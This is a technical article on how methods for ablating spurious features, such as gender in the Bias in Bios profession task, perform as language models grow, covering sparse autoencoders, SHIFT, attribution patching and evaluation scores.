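# How methods for removing spurious features from language models perform as the models grow

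## Spurious features and the methods that remove them

A text classifier assigns labels to pieces of text, which it learns to do from examples that people have labelled. A spurious feature is a property of the text that predicts the label in those examples but is not what the task is about. For example, suppose a classifier has to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman. Profession is the intended feature, the one the classifier is meant to use, and gender is the spurious feature. A classifier that used only the words "he" and "she" would label all of the training data correctly but would mislabel male nurses as professors.

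*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses an ambiguous training set, in which the spurious and intended features always agree, so the labels do not distinguish them. The set is drawn from Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies that provides most of the evidence on model size.

Other tasks also have shortcuts. For classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another, *UNMASK* (2026) lists word overlap between the two sentences as a spurious cue for "follows" and a negation in the second sentence as a spurious cue for "contradicts". *DDB* (2025) gives the example of recognising blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people in the dataset are women with long hair, so gender and hair length also predict the label. *DDB* defines core features (another name for intended ones) causally, as those that determine the correct label,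 and spurious features as those that correlate with it through some peculiarity of the dataset.

Somebody has to say what the task is about, because a statistic computed on the training data can't separate spurious features from intended ones. *FiLoRA* (2026) ranked groups of features by mutual information with the label, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the label, and several of the top twenty groups were mainly spurious. Marks and colleagues argue that the problem with an unintended signal is that nobody meant the model to use it, however well it predicts the label.

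Once somebody has said so, reliance on the spurious feature has an exact definition. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) keeps the spurious feature *s* of an example, replaces the intended feature with one drawn independently, *x̃*, and takes the covariance between the model's output on this mixture and the original label *g*:

C = Cov( f(x̃, s), g )

For the biographies, this means keeping the "she" of a nurse's biography and replacing the professional content with that of a randomly chosen biography. If the output still tracks the original label, the information can only have come from gender. A model that does not use *s* has C = 0.

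### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. The activation encodes what the model has computed so far about the token and its context. In a biography, this may include the subject's gender, the field of work and the grammar of the sentence. This information is spread across the whole list, and a single entry, or neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things.

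A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes activations as its input. Marks and colleagues build theirs by averaging the residual-stream activations of one layer over all the tokens of a biography, which gives one vector *h* per biography, and then fitting a logistic regression:

P(nurse) = σ(w · h + c)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model stays fixed, and training adjusts only the weights *w* and the offset *c*. On the ambiguous set, a *w* along the direction that separates men from women fits about as well as one along the direction that separates professors from nurses. Which direction training produces depends on how strongly the activations express each one.

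To remove gender from *h* one has to find it there, and single neurons are a poor place to look. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite activations in more legible units. It splits an activation *x* into a sum:

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called an SAE feature. The coefficient fᵢ(x), which is never negative, gives the strength of that feature on this token, *b* is a constant, and ε(x) is the error, the part that the sum doesn't reproduce. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the total of the coefficients, and the penalty drives most of them to zero. For Pythia-70M, a very small language model, Marks and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 features for activations of only 512 numbers. In the residual stream, between 54 and 108 features are active on an average token, depending on the layer. The SAEs they use for the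 larger Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features and a slightly different rule for when a feature is active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that a feature stays at zero until its input passes a learned threshold, and above the threshold the value goes through unchanged.

Many of the features are interpretable. One feature in Pythia-70M is active on female-related words in biographies of women and raises the probability of words such as "husband" and "née". Another is active on "nurse" and "RN". Someone building a profession classifier would remove the first feature and keep the second.

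Removal here means ablation: setting a feature or neuron to zero, or to its average, so that later computation cannot use its variation. Because the features, the constant and the error add up to the original activation, one can put the SAE into the model's forward pass without changing anything, and then change one term. Zeroing feature *i* turns *x* into

x′ = x − fᵢ(x) vᵢ

and the remaining layers run on x′. Mean-ablation subtracts only the feature's departure from its average. Zero is a natural resting value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens anyway. It is less so for a neuron, and Marks and colleagues accordingly zero the SAE features in their classifier experiments but set neurons to their mean. There is also a shorter route. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, train the classifier directly on the SAE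 coefficients of one layer, so that ablation just puts zeros in the classifier's input and no later layer has to run.

Ablation removes only the features that someone has selected. Information about gender may also remain in features that nobody recognised as gendered and in the error term, which no one can interpret. In the first version of their paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported that the error term accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in Pythia-70M's activations.

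### What each method changes, and what data it needs

The methods alter different parts of the system, but the data they require usually matters more when choosing among them. Some need only the ambiguous set, while the rest need examples in which the two features disagree, in this case male nurses and female professors. Marks and colleagues call such examples disambiguating data and observe that nearly all earlier work depends on them.

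| Method | What it changes | Labelled data | Needs male nurses and female professors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating features that a person has picked | Activations, or the classifier's input | Original training set | No |
| Ablating, then retraining on the original data | The above, plus the classifier's weights | Original training set | No |
| Concept bottleneck probing | The classifier's input | Original training set, plus a set of concepts | No |
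| Reweighting groups, or optimising for the worst one | The classifier's weights | Training set that contains every group | Yes |
| Retraining on balanced data | The classifier's weights | New set with equal groups | Yes |
| Erasing a concept from the representation | Activations | Labels for the spurious feature | Yes |

Ablation doesn't need examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree if a person chooses which features to remove. In SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, a person inspects the SAE features behind a classifier's decisions and ablates those unrelated to the task. This requires a trained SAE for the model and features that a person can interpret. A program can instead select the features that contribute most to predicting gender on a balanced set, but that set must include disagreeing examples such as male nurses.

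Retraining on the original data by itself produces the same classifier, because the activations and labels are the same. But if ablation has removed gender from the activations, retraining on those labels can only teach the classifier to use profession. Concept bottleneck probing, which Marks and colleagues adapted from work on models that combine text and images, instead limits the classifier's input to a list of scores, each measuring how close the activation lies to one of a set of concepts.

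Reweighting methods divide the training examples into groups that share one label and one value of the spurious feature, so the biographies have four groups. If male nurses make up one per cent of the training data, one can give each of them more weight, or train to minimise the error on whichever group has the highest error. Reweighting cannot help if the data contain no male nurses. Many of these methods also need a record of each example's group. All but one of the correction methods compared in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) require it. Methods that guess the groups avoid the labelling, but the data must still contain the rare examples. Retraining on balanced data is the most direct remedy where such data exist, and a classifier trained that way from the start (the oracle) serves as a reference level for the other methods.

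Concept erasure uses gender labels to find the directions in the activations that predict gender, and then removes them. In the ambiguous set, the gender and profession labels divide the examples identically, so erasure would also remove directions that the task needs. Gender labels from another collection of text would work if gender and profession vary separately there. A cruder method is to edit the text itself. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) mentions the practice of deleting identity terms from comments before a toxicity classifier processes them. For biographies, one could delete pronouns and first names, which requires only a word list but leaves in any gender cues that the list misses.

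Male nurses are not hard to find, so developers could add them to a training set that has none. Marks and colleagues have in mind cases that are harder to fix. Sometimes the examples of each class come from a different source, so the source reveals the label. They also cite a concern about language models trained on human feedback. The approval of the person giving feedback and the behaviour the developers want may predict the reward equally well throughout training, in which case the developers have no examples that separate the two.

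### Model size

Size can mean the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the number of layers, or the width, which is the length of each activation. All three rise together in the models discussed here. Total parameter counts can be misleading because they include the embeddings, the table that turns each token into its starting vector, whose size depends heavily on the vocabulary. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) names its models by total parameters but recommends the count without embeddings for measuring size. The figures for the larger two models below come from *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on that family.

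| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters without embeddings | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 18.9 million | 300 billion tokens |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 2,304 | 2.02 billion | 2 trillion tokens |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 3,584 | 8.32 billion | 8 trillion tokens |

The models are very unevenly spaced in size. The parameter count without embeddings grows about 107-fold from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-2B (going by the model names, it would be about 30-fold), then about fourfold from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. The models were also trained differently. Pythia-70M learned to predict the next token of its training text, while both Gemma models learned by distillation, i.e. by matching the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each possible next token. Their SAEs differ too, and Pythia-70M has more SAE features per activation than Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia suite would allow a cleaner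 comparison because its eight sizes, which go up to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same data in the same order, but the central experiments use only the smallest.

Older work on spurious features mostly uses the BERT family. Google released the first two models in 2018: BERT-base, with 12 layers and about 110 million parameters, and BERT-large, with 24 layers and about 340 million. Researchers usually fine-tune these models, adjusting all the weights to the task, whereas the biography experiments keep the language model's weights fixed and fit a probe.

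Removing a spurious feature could plausibly become easier or harder as models grow. A larger model may represent profession more distinctly, in its own direction, so that ablating gender does little damage and the classifier can still rely on profession. Or it may entangle the two, for instance by developing a feature for female nurses, so that removing the gender information also removes some of the information about profession. It may also encode gender in more places than researchers think to check.

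Theory does not settle whether removing a spurious feature helps, even in a much simpler setting. Khani and Liang study linear regression with fewer training examples than input features, where many solutions fit the data and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose the true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, the spurious feature is *s* = z₁ + αz₂, and the only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so *s* = 1 and y = 2. Without *s*, training picks 2z₁, which ignores z₂. With *s*, it puts a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and *s*, because the squared weights then add up to 2 instead of 4. The resulting prediction is 2z₁ + αz₂. If α is 2, this prediction is exactly right, so removing *s* does harm. If α is −2, the error on z₂ is twice what it would be without *s*, so removal helps.

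Whether removing a spurious feature lowers the error depends on directions absent from the training data. Khani and Liang prove that no condition on the spurious feature and the target alone, not even balance between them, guarantees that removal lowers the error. For the same number of biographies, a probe on a wider model has more of these directions, but we can find out only by measuring whether they resemble the case of α = 2 or α = −2.

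## Designing a test that shows whether the spurious feature is gone

The ambiguous set cannot separate profession from gender, so a useful test must include male nurses and female professors. Its scores must also distinguish a classifier that still uses gender from one the ablation has damaged.

### The biographies and the two sets

In 2019, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues published *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of English-language biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Medical Bios*, a smaller dataset of the same kind, the team searched for lines that begin with two capitalised words, as a name does, followed by "is a" and a job title from the official US list of occupations. Each record in *Bias in Bios* contains a text, a number for one of 28 professions and a 0 or 1 for male or female. The version LabHC distributes has about 257,000 biographies for training,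 99,000 for testing and 40,000 for development.

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reproduces two of the biographies. One describes a nurse manager at a burn treatment centre, and nearly every sentence contains "she" or "her". The other describes an electrical engineer's career, from "his education" to a post at Iowa State University. Both also contain job titles, such as "Staff Nurse" and "Assistant Professor", so the intended feature, profession, is about as easy to find as the spurious one, gender.

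Marks and colleagues kept only the professors and nurses and drew two sets from them:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | Ambiguous and balanced sets | Balanced set only |
| Nurses | Balanced set only | Ambiguous and balanced sets |

The balanced set has equal numbers of biographies from all four combinations of profession and gender, and each biography is labeled with both. The classifier trains on the ambiguous set and is scored only on the balanced set.

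Marks and colleagues sample the data in a notebook in their code and do not state the size of either set in the paper. Yin and colleagues, who extended the test to Gemma-2-9B, give no sizes either. LabHC's figures do give an upper limit on the balanced set, because none of its groups can be larger than the number of male nurses in the data. Nurses of both sexes make up 4.78 per cent of the biographies, or about 12,300 in the training portion and 4,700 in the test portion.

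The number of biographies in each group matters because an accuracy *p* measured on *n* biographies has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). If each group had 500 biographies, an accuracy of 90 per cent would have a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. A difference of one or two points between two methods on their worst group could then easily be due to chance. Neither paper gives error bars for its biography scores.

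### Three scores

Profession accuracy, P, is the share of the balanced set for which the classifier predicts the right profession. Gender accuracy, G, is the share of those same predictions that match the gender label when "nurse" is counted as "female" and "professor" as "male". A perfect profession classifier has a G of 50 per cent, because half of the nurses in the balanced set are men and half of the professors are women. A classifier that used only gender would have a G of 100 per cent and a P of 50 per cent.

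Worst-group accuracy is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) also uses the lowest group accuracy for tasks with more labels, and therefore more groups.

Yin and colleagues describe G differently, as how predictable gender is "from the predictor's representation", but both papers very likely score it on the classifier's own predictions. Taken literally, Yin and colleagues' description would mean training a second probe to find gender in the activations that the classifier receives. The original classifier and the oracle are trained on different data but read the same language model's activations, so a second probe should find gender equally well for both. On Pythia-70M, however, G is 87.4 per cent for the original classifier and 49.4 per cent for the oracle. Both values are also identical to those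 that Marks and colleagues had published.

G measures whether the classifier uses gender, so a value near 50 does not show that the activations no longer encode it. The oracle is the clearest example, since its input activations still contain all the gender information that the original classifier relied on. Testing whether that information is gone would require training a separate gender probe on biographies in which gender and profession vary independently. Retraining the profession classifier on the ambiguous set after ablation is a partial check, because G would rise again if gender were still easy to extract from the activations.

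### Reading P and G together

P and G together contain more information than either does alone. Let *a* be the accuracy on the half of the balanced set where gender agrees with the stereotype (male professors and female nurses), and *b* the accuracy on the other half. Since the halves are equal in size,

P = (a + b) / 2

In the stereotypical half, a prediction that matches the profession also matches the gender. In the other half, a prediction that matches the profession misses the gender, and the reverse, so the share that matches gender there is 1 − b. Hence

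G = (a + 1 − b) / 2

Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

a = P + G − 0.5

b = P − G + 0.5

For the original Pythia-70M classifier, P is 61.9 per cent and G is 87.4, so *a* is 99.3 per cent and *b* is 24.5. The classifier is almost never wrong about male professors or female nurses, but it is wrong about three in four female professors and male nurses. It has learned a rule very well, and the rule is mostly about gender. P alone doesn't show this, because a classifier that struggled with biographies in general could also score 61.9.

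The table compares it with three idealised classifiers and with two classifiers that Marks and colleagues altered by ablation, without retraining. One is Pythia-70M after they set the 55 neurons most responsible for its gender accuracy to their average values. The other is Gemma-2-2B after SHIFT.

| Classifier | P | G | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, uses only profession | 100 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
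| Uses only gender | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pythia-70M, original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 24.5 |
| Pythia-70M, 55 neurons ablated | 75.5 | 73.2 | 98.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after SHIFT | 76.0 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 74.5 |

The two ablated classifiers have almost the same P, but they fail in different ways. The Pythia-70M classifier still relies on gender and correctly classifies only half of the people who don't fit the stereotype. The Gemma-2-2B classifier hardly relies on gender any more, but it now does worse on the stereotypical cases, which it got right 99.6 per cent of the time before ablation. More debiasing might help the Pythia-70M classifier, but the Gemma-2-2B classifier needs repair, for instance by retraining.

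The equation for G can be rearranged as G − 0.5 = (a − b)/2, so the distance of G from 50 per cent is half the gap between the two halves. A G well below 50 per cent would mean that the classifier does better on male nurses and female professors than on the stereotypical cases, which Yin and colleagues call over-correction. G is also related to the covariance C, which the previous section used to define reliance on a spurious feature. Gender and profession vary independently in the balanced set, as that definition requires, and if the output is the predicted label (0 or 1), then C = (G − 0.5)/2. For the original Pythia-70M classifier, C is 0.187, out of a maximum of 0.25.

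P and G don't show how the errors are divided within each half, but worst-group accuracy can help show this. For the original Pythia-70M classifier, worst-group accuracy is 24.4 per cent, almost equal to *b*, so the classifier does about equally badly on male nurses and female professors. For the original Gemma-2-2B classifier, *b* is 35.8 per cent and worst-group accuracy is 18.2 per cent, so accuracy on the other non-stereotypical group is about 53 per cent.

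After SHIFT, Gemma-2-2B's worst group scores 50.0 per cent, although both halves average above 74. That group can't be in the stereotypical half, because the other group there would need an accuracy of 105 per cent to produce the average. So it must be either the male nurses or the female professors, and the other of those two must score about 99. The most likely explanation is that the classifier now favours one profession regardless of gender. Zeroing features can cause this because it removes what they usually added to the classifier's score but doesn't change the offset, which was fitted with those features present. G stays near 50 because the shift affects men and women alike. If all four group accuracies were published, readers wouldn't have to infer which group scored worst.

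The derived values of *a* and *b* are approximate. After SHIFT and retraining, Marks and colleagues report a worst group of 92.9 per cent for Gemma-2-2B, but P and G imply a *b* of 92.6, and the worst group can't be better than an average that includes it. Two of Yin and colleagues' results for the same model have the same problem, by 0.6 points each. Slightly unequal halves would explain it. If a share *q* of the test set fits the stereotype, the formulas become

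a = (P + G − 1 + q) / 2q

b = (P − G + 1 − q) / 2(1 − q)

and a *q* of 50.4 per cent instead of 50 is enough to remove the contradiction in Marks and colleagues' figures. Differences of less than about a point in *a* or *b* are best ignored.

### Controls, skylines and the oracle

If P rises and G falls after someone ablates a set of features, several explanations are possible. Marks and colleagues ran comparisons to distinguish between them.

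They first zeroed as many randomly chosen SAE features as a person had selected for SHIFT (55 in Pythia-70M and 43 in Gemma-2-2B). P went from 61.9 to 61.8 per cent in Pythia-70M and from 67.7 to 67.3 in Gemma-2-2B, so removing a few dozen features is not enough by itself to weaken the reliance on gender. But this control is lenient, because most randomly chosen features will rarely activate on professional biographies, and zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would use random features with the same average activity on the biographies as the selected ones.

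A "skyline" is a reference that uses information denied to the method under test. For the feature skyline, Marks and colleagues ranked the features in the circuit by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, and zeroed the top 55 or 43. This separates the quality of the selection from the effect of ablation itself. If SHIFT fell far short of the skyline, the person probably selected the wrong features. If both fell short of the oracle by a similar amount, better selection would not help much. On Gemma-2-2B, P is 76.0 per cent for SHIFT, 80.8 for the skyline and 95.0 for the oracle, so most of SHIFT's shortfall from the oracle is not due to poor selection. The skyline should be compared with SHIFT before retraining, because the skyline classifiers are not retrained.

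The skyline is not an upper bound on performance. On Pythia-70M, its worst group scores 62.9 per cent, while SHIFT's scores 76.0. The skyline selects features for removal only by their effect on gender accuracy, so it can also remove features that are useful for recognising professions.

The neuron skyline repeats the procedure with neurons to test whether SAE features are needed. It did worse than SHIFT on both models, which Marks and colleagues attribute to neurons that are used for both gender and profession. But they ablated the same number of neurons as features, which may underestimate how well neurons can work. In their experiments on subject-verb agreement, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. A skyline with several hundred neurons would better test whether neurons suffice.

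The oracle, trained on balanced data, shows how much profession information a probe can extract from a model's activations when the labels are unambiguous. Its P on Pythia-70M is 93.0 per cent. A debiased classifier that scores 93 is therefore probably losing no accuracy to gender, and its remaining errors come from the activations, the biographies or the labels. The oracle's score is also the upper end of the gap when a gain is reported as the share of the gap closed. The oracle has to train on different biographies from those used for scoring, or its accuracy will be too high. Even then, a debiased classifier can score higher than the oracle. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, CircuitLasso with retraining reaches 94.2 per cent on Pythia-70M.

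None of these controls tests whether a much simpler edit would work as well. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting the gendered words is enough.

### Keeping the balanced set out of the design

The balanced set contains exactly the information that the ambiguous set lacks. If one classifier uses profession and another uses gender, both can have perfect accuracy on the ambiguous set. A researcher who scores both on the balanced set and keeps the better one has used the labels of the male nurses and female professors to choose between them, so the final score is no evidence of what the method can do without such labels. The same is true if the candidates are different layers, different sets of ablated features or the same classifier at different points in training. With many candidates, the highest score also tends to be partly luck, because the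 scores are noisy.

Marks and colleagues mostly avoid this. The person who selects features for SHIFT looks at the text that activates each feature and the words it promotes, which takes no additional labelled data. For Pythia-70M, they chose the penultimate layer based on accuracy on held-out ambiguous biographies. The human step still has a weakness, because someone who already knows that the test concerns gender will look for gendered features. Results from an annotator who knew only the task (telling professors from nurses) would be stronger evidence that the method works on unknown spurious features.

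Marks and colleagues made one exception. In Gemma-2-2B, many layers did equally well on ambiguous biographies, so they used the balanced set to choose between them. They took layer 22, where the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. This doesn't directly favour SHIFT over the other methods, since all of them start from the same classifier, but the lower starting point allows a larger raw gain. They didn't choose Pythia-70M's layer this way, so part of any difference in raw gain between the two models could come from the choice of layer. Yin and colleagues also use layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B.

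When researchers fine-tune the whole model, the stopping point can matter as much as the layer. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test data levelled off after about three passes through the training set, while accuracy on examples that break the spurious pattern kept rising until about the tenth. In some of LaBonte and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. Ordinary accuracy would not show when to stop in either case, so researchers may be tempted to use the test set to decide.

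It is safest to fix the stopping point beforehand, as Marks and colleagues did by training their probes for one pass over the data. A researcher may also set aside a balanced dataset for such decisions, but must then count it as data the method needs. The natural baseline is then a classifier trained directly on that dataset. LaBonte and colleagues show that, on their benchmarks, researchers can tune without group labels by using accuracy on the worst class. This does not work for the ambiguous biographies, because each class contains only one group and a classifier that relies on gender does well on both classes.

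### Tests in which the correlation is imperfect

Much of the other evidence on model size comes from datasets where the spurious feature predicts the label only some of the time. In CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the task is to recognise toxic ones. The spurious feature is a mention of an identity, such as male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian or Muslim. MultiNLI uses the sentence-pair task mentioned earlier, with three labels (contradiction, follows, neither) and negation in the second sentence as the spurious feature. LaBonte and colleagues give the number of training examples in each group:

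| Dataset | Label | Without spurious feature | With spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 148,186 | 90,337 |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 12,731 | 17,784 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 57,498 | 11,158 |
| MultiNLI | Follows | 67,376 | 1,521 |
| MultiNLI | Neither | 66,630 | 1,992 |

The correlation in CivilComments is weak. About 16 per cent of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8 per cent of the rest. A classifier that called a comment toxic whenever it mentioned an identity, and harmless otherwise, would be right 62 per cent of the time on the training data, whereas one that called every comment harmless would be right 89 per cent of the time. A sensible training procedure would therefore learn at most to raise a comment's toxicity score when it mentions an identity, and would not rely on the mention as heavily as a classifier relies on gender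 in the biographies. Harmless comments also outnumber toxic ones by almost eight to one, and this imbalance alone can lower accuracy on both toxic groups. A low worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is therefore weaker evidence that a classifier relies on a spurious feature than the same number on the biographies.

Some researchers keep the identities separate instead of merging them into one feature, which produces more groups. Because the score is the lowest across all groups, results from the two versions are not comparable.

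MultiNLI has equal numbers of each label, and its negations are more informative, since 76 per cent of the examples that contain one are contradictions. But only 7 per cent of all examples contain a negation, so a classifier has to rely on something else for the rest. The training set has 3,513 exceptions (1.7 per cent), which contain a negation but are not contradictions. The smallest group in the test set has 886 examples, so an accuracy of 80 per cent on that group has a standard error of 1.3 points.

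Even so small a share of counterexamples makes training penalise the spurious rule. The usual training loss for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If a biography classifier follows gender with 99 per cent confidence, each stereotypical case adds 0.01 to its total loss, but a single male nurse adds 4.6, about as much as 460 stereotypical cases. The classifier can reduce this loss by learning the intended feature or, if it is flexible enough, by memorising the exceptions. The ambiguous set has no counterexamples, so training on it doesn't penalise the spurious rule in this way. Counterexamples also let researchers estimate worst-group accuracy on held-out training data, without using the test set.

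Tu and colleagues tested how much pre-trained models depend on such exceptions, using MultiNLI's other spurious cue, word overlap between the two sentences. In the full training set of 393,000 pairs, only 727 are exceptions in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first even though all its words occur there. Tu and colleagues took all the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow, removed more and more of them, starting with those with the most overlap, and tested the models on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs constructed to defeat the cue. Accuracy fell sharply, and with 6.4 per cent removed most of the pre-trained models were close to guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random didn't change accuracy. The models had evidently learned to resist the cue from the exceptions in the task's training data, since their general pre-training was the same throughout.

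The number of exceptions needed depends on how hard the intended feature is to learn. Tu and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on recognising paraphrases, using training data with 247 pairs that contain exactly the same words but differ in meaning. Pre-training helped much less on test pairs of this kind. When they trained models directly on such pairs, accuracy rose slowly and only approached 90 per cent after nearly 12,000 examples, while the same number of HANS pairs quickly brought every model to 100 per cent. Telling a nurse from a professor is presumably fairly easy to learn, so a modest number of male nurses in the training set might remove most of the bias that the biography experiments are designed to study. LaBonte and colleagues write that their findings, which come from data with some minority examples, would probably not carry over to data with none.

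## Finding and ablating spurious features at three model sizes

The biography classifiers train on data with no male nurses or female professors, so training never penalizes them for using gender. SHIFT and CircuitLasso instead look for gender inside the language model, ranking SAE features by how much they affect the classifier. A person then decides which of the top features are irrelevant to the task, and the method sets those to zero.

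SHIFT, the method of Marks and colleagues, has five steps:

1. Train a probe on the ambiguous set.
2. For every SAE feature in the layers up to the probe, estimate how much the probe's loss would change if that feature were zero.
3. Keep the features with the largest estimated effects.
4. Have a person judge whether each of these is relevant to the task.
5. Zero the irrelevant ones and run the same probe on the altered model.

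An optional sixth step retrains the probe on the altered activations.

### Estimating the effect of every feature

The quantity in step 2 is the indirect effect: the change in some score *m* when one sets a single part of the model by hand and lets everything after it run as usual. In their experiments on grammar, Marks and colleagues compare pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and *m* is the model's preference for "are" over "is". They run the model on the first input but give the component *a* the value it has on the second:

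IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

Here do(a = a′) stands for setting *a* to a′ by hand. Biographies don't come in pairs, so for the classifiers a′ is zero:

IE = m(x | do(a = 0)) − m(x)

The score *m* is now the probe's loss. A positive effect means that removing the feature raises the loss, so the probe was using that feature to reach the right answer. On the ambiguous set, features for "she" and features for "nurse" both have positive effects, because both predict the label. The effect therefore shows which features the probe uses but not which ones it should use, so a person has to judge that in step 4.

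Measuring a feature's effect exactly takes one run of the model for each feature on each biography. Each layer has three SAEs, one each for the attention part, the feed-forward part (the MLP) and the residual stream, and Pythia-70M has another for the embeddings. Up to the layer that the probe reads, Pythia-70M has 16 SAEs with about 524,000 features in total, and Gemma-2-2B has 69 SAEs with about 1.13 million.

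A first-order approximation, known as attribution patching, avoids these runs:

IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which the loss changes as *a* changes, and a single backward pass through the model computes it for all features at once. For a pair of inputs, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass. With a′ = 0 there is no second input, so one of each is enough. For an SAE feature with direction vᵢ and coefficient fᵢ(x), the chain rule turns the estimate into

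IE ≈ −fᵢ(x) (∇ₓm · vᵢ)

A feature thus scores highly if it is strongly active and the loss is sensitive to movement along its direction.

Marks and colleagues hold the SAE's error term constant while differentiating with respect to the features. The obvious code computes the error as the activation minus the SAE's reconstruction of it. If the error isn't held constant, any increase in a feature comes with an equal decrease in the error, and automatic differentiation gives every feature a gradient of zero.

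The approximation assumes that the loss keeps changing at its current rate as the feature falls to zero, which is a poor assumption for a confident classifier. Suppose a nurse's biography gets a score of 6, which corresponds to a probability of 99.8 per cent, and one gender feature contributes 4 of those 6 points. Without the feature, the score is 2, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss rises from 0.002 to 0.127, so the exact effect is 0.124. But the first-order estimate is only 0.010, because near a score of 6 the loss hardly changes as the score changes.

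Integrated gradients improve on this by averaging the gradient over N points between the two values:

IE ≈ (a′ − a) · (1/N) Σ ∇ₐm, evaluated at αa + (1 − α)a′ for α = 0, 1/N, …, (N − 1)/N

With the ten points that Marks and colleagues use, the estimate in the example is 0.149, which is somewhat too high but about the right size. Each point needs its own round of one forward and one backward pass. Features can share a round only if none of them feeds into another, which is true of features from the same SAE but not of features from successive layers. At ten points per SAE, the search takes up to 160 rounds for the Pythia-70M probe and up to 690 for the Gemma-2-2B probe, so integrated gradients need more compute relative to attribution patching as models get deeper.

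Marks and colleagues compared both approximations with exact effects on 30 sentences from one of their grammar tasks. Attribution patching was generally accurate, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients corrected much of this, so Marks and colleagues used it throughout. The early layers matter for the biographies because they mostly process individual words, including pronouns. However, the comparison used a different task and score from those used for the biography classifiers, whose losses may be flatter.

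Even measuring each feature's effect exactly can miss features that duplicate each other. Suppose the score is 10, and a pronoun feature and a feature for female names each contribute 4. Zeroing either one leaves a score of 6 and raises the loss by 0.002. Zeroing both leaves a score of 2 and raises the loss by 0.127. Because each feature looks unimportant by itself, a threshold could exclude both. One remedy is to repeat the search after the first round of ablation, when the remaining copies have become more important.

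Marks and colleagues score each feature by adding up its effects over all the tokens of a biography, then averaging these sums over biographies. They keep the features whose average has an absolute value above a threshold (0.1 for Pythia-70M), which leaves 67 features in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2-2B. They also estimate each feature's effect on later features, which connects the features into a circuit, but the ablation uses only the list of features.

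### Judging which features are relevant

Marks and colleagues looked up each listed feature on Neuronpedia, a public website that shows the passages that activate a feature most strongly and the words it promotes. They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia-70M irrelevant to the task, and 43 of the 46 in Gemma-2-2B. Many of the Pythia-70M features simply detect gendered pronouns or names. The features they kept include the one for "nurse" and "RN" and one for passages about science and academia.

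This step works only if people can tell what a feature stands for. Marks and colleagues asked raters to score the interpretability of features and neurons in Pythia-70M from 0 to 100:

| | Random sample | The 30 with the largest effects on the biography task |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 52.8 | 81.5 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 36.0 |

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues expect that ordinary raters would disagree more. Still, the features that people judge in SHIFT are much easier to interpret than the average feature. Marks and colleagues also tried to run SHIFT on neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable. For instance, one neuron responded to the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly to any word containing a capital letter or a number, so nobody could say whether it had more to do with gender or with profession.

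Gemma-2-2B also has features that are hard to interpret. Some are active mainly on the marker at the start of every input, and the words they promote are uninformative, but they can have large indirect effects. Marks and colleagues did not annotate or ablate these features. They also excluded these features from the feature skyline, so the skyline can't be used to measure how much leaving them in place hurt the results.

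A second difference between the models is that SHIFT had access to embedding features in Pythia-70M but not in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-70M, 10 of the 55 ablated features come directly after the embeddings, and *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that without them worst-group accuracy reaches only 58.5 per cent instead of 76. For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope but left out its embedding SAEs, which are experimental and have only 4,000 features.

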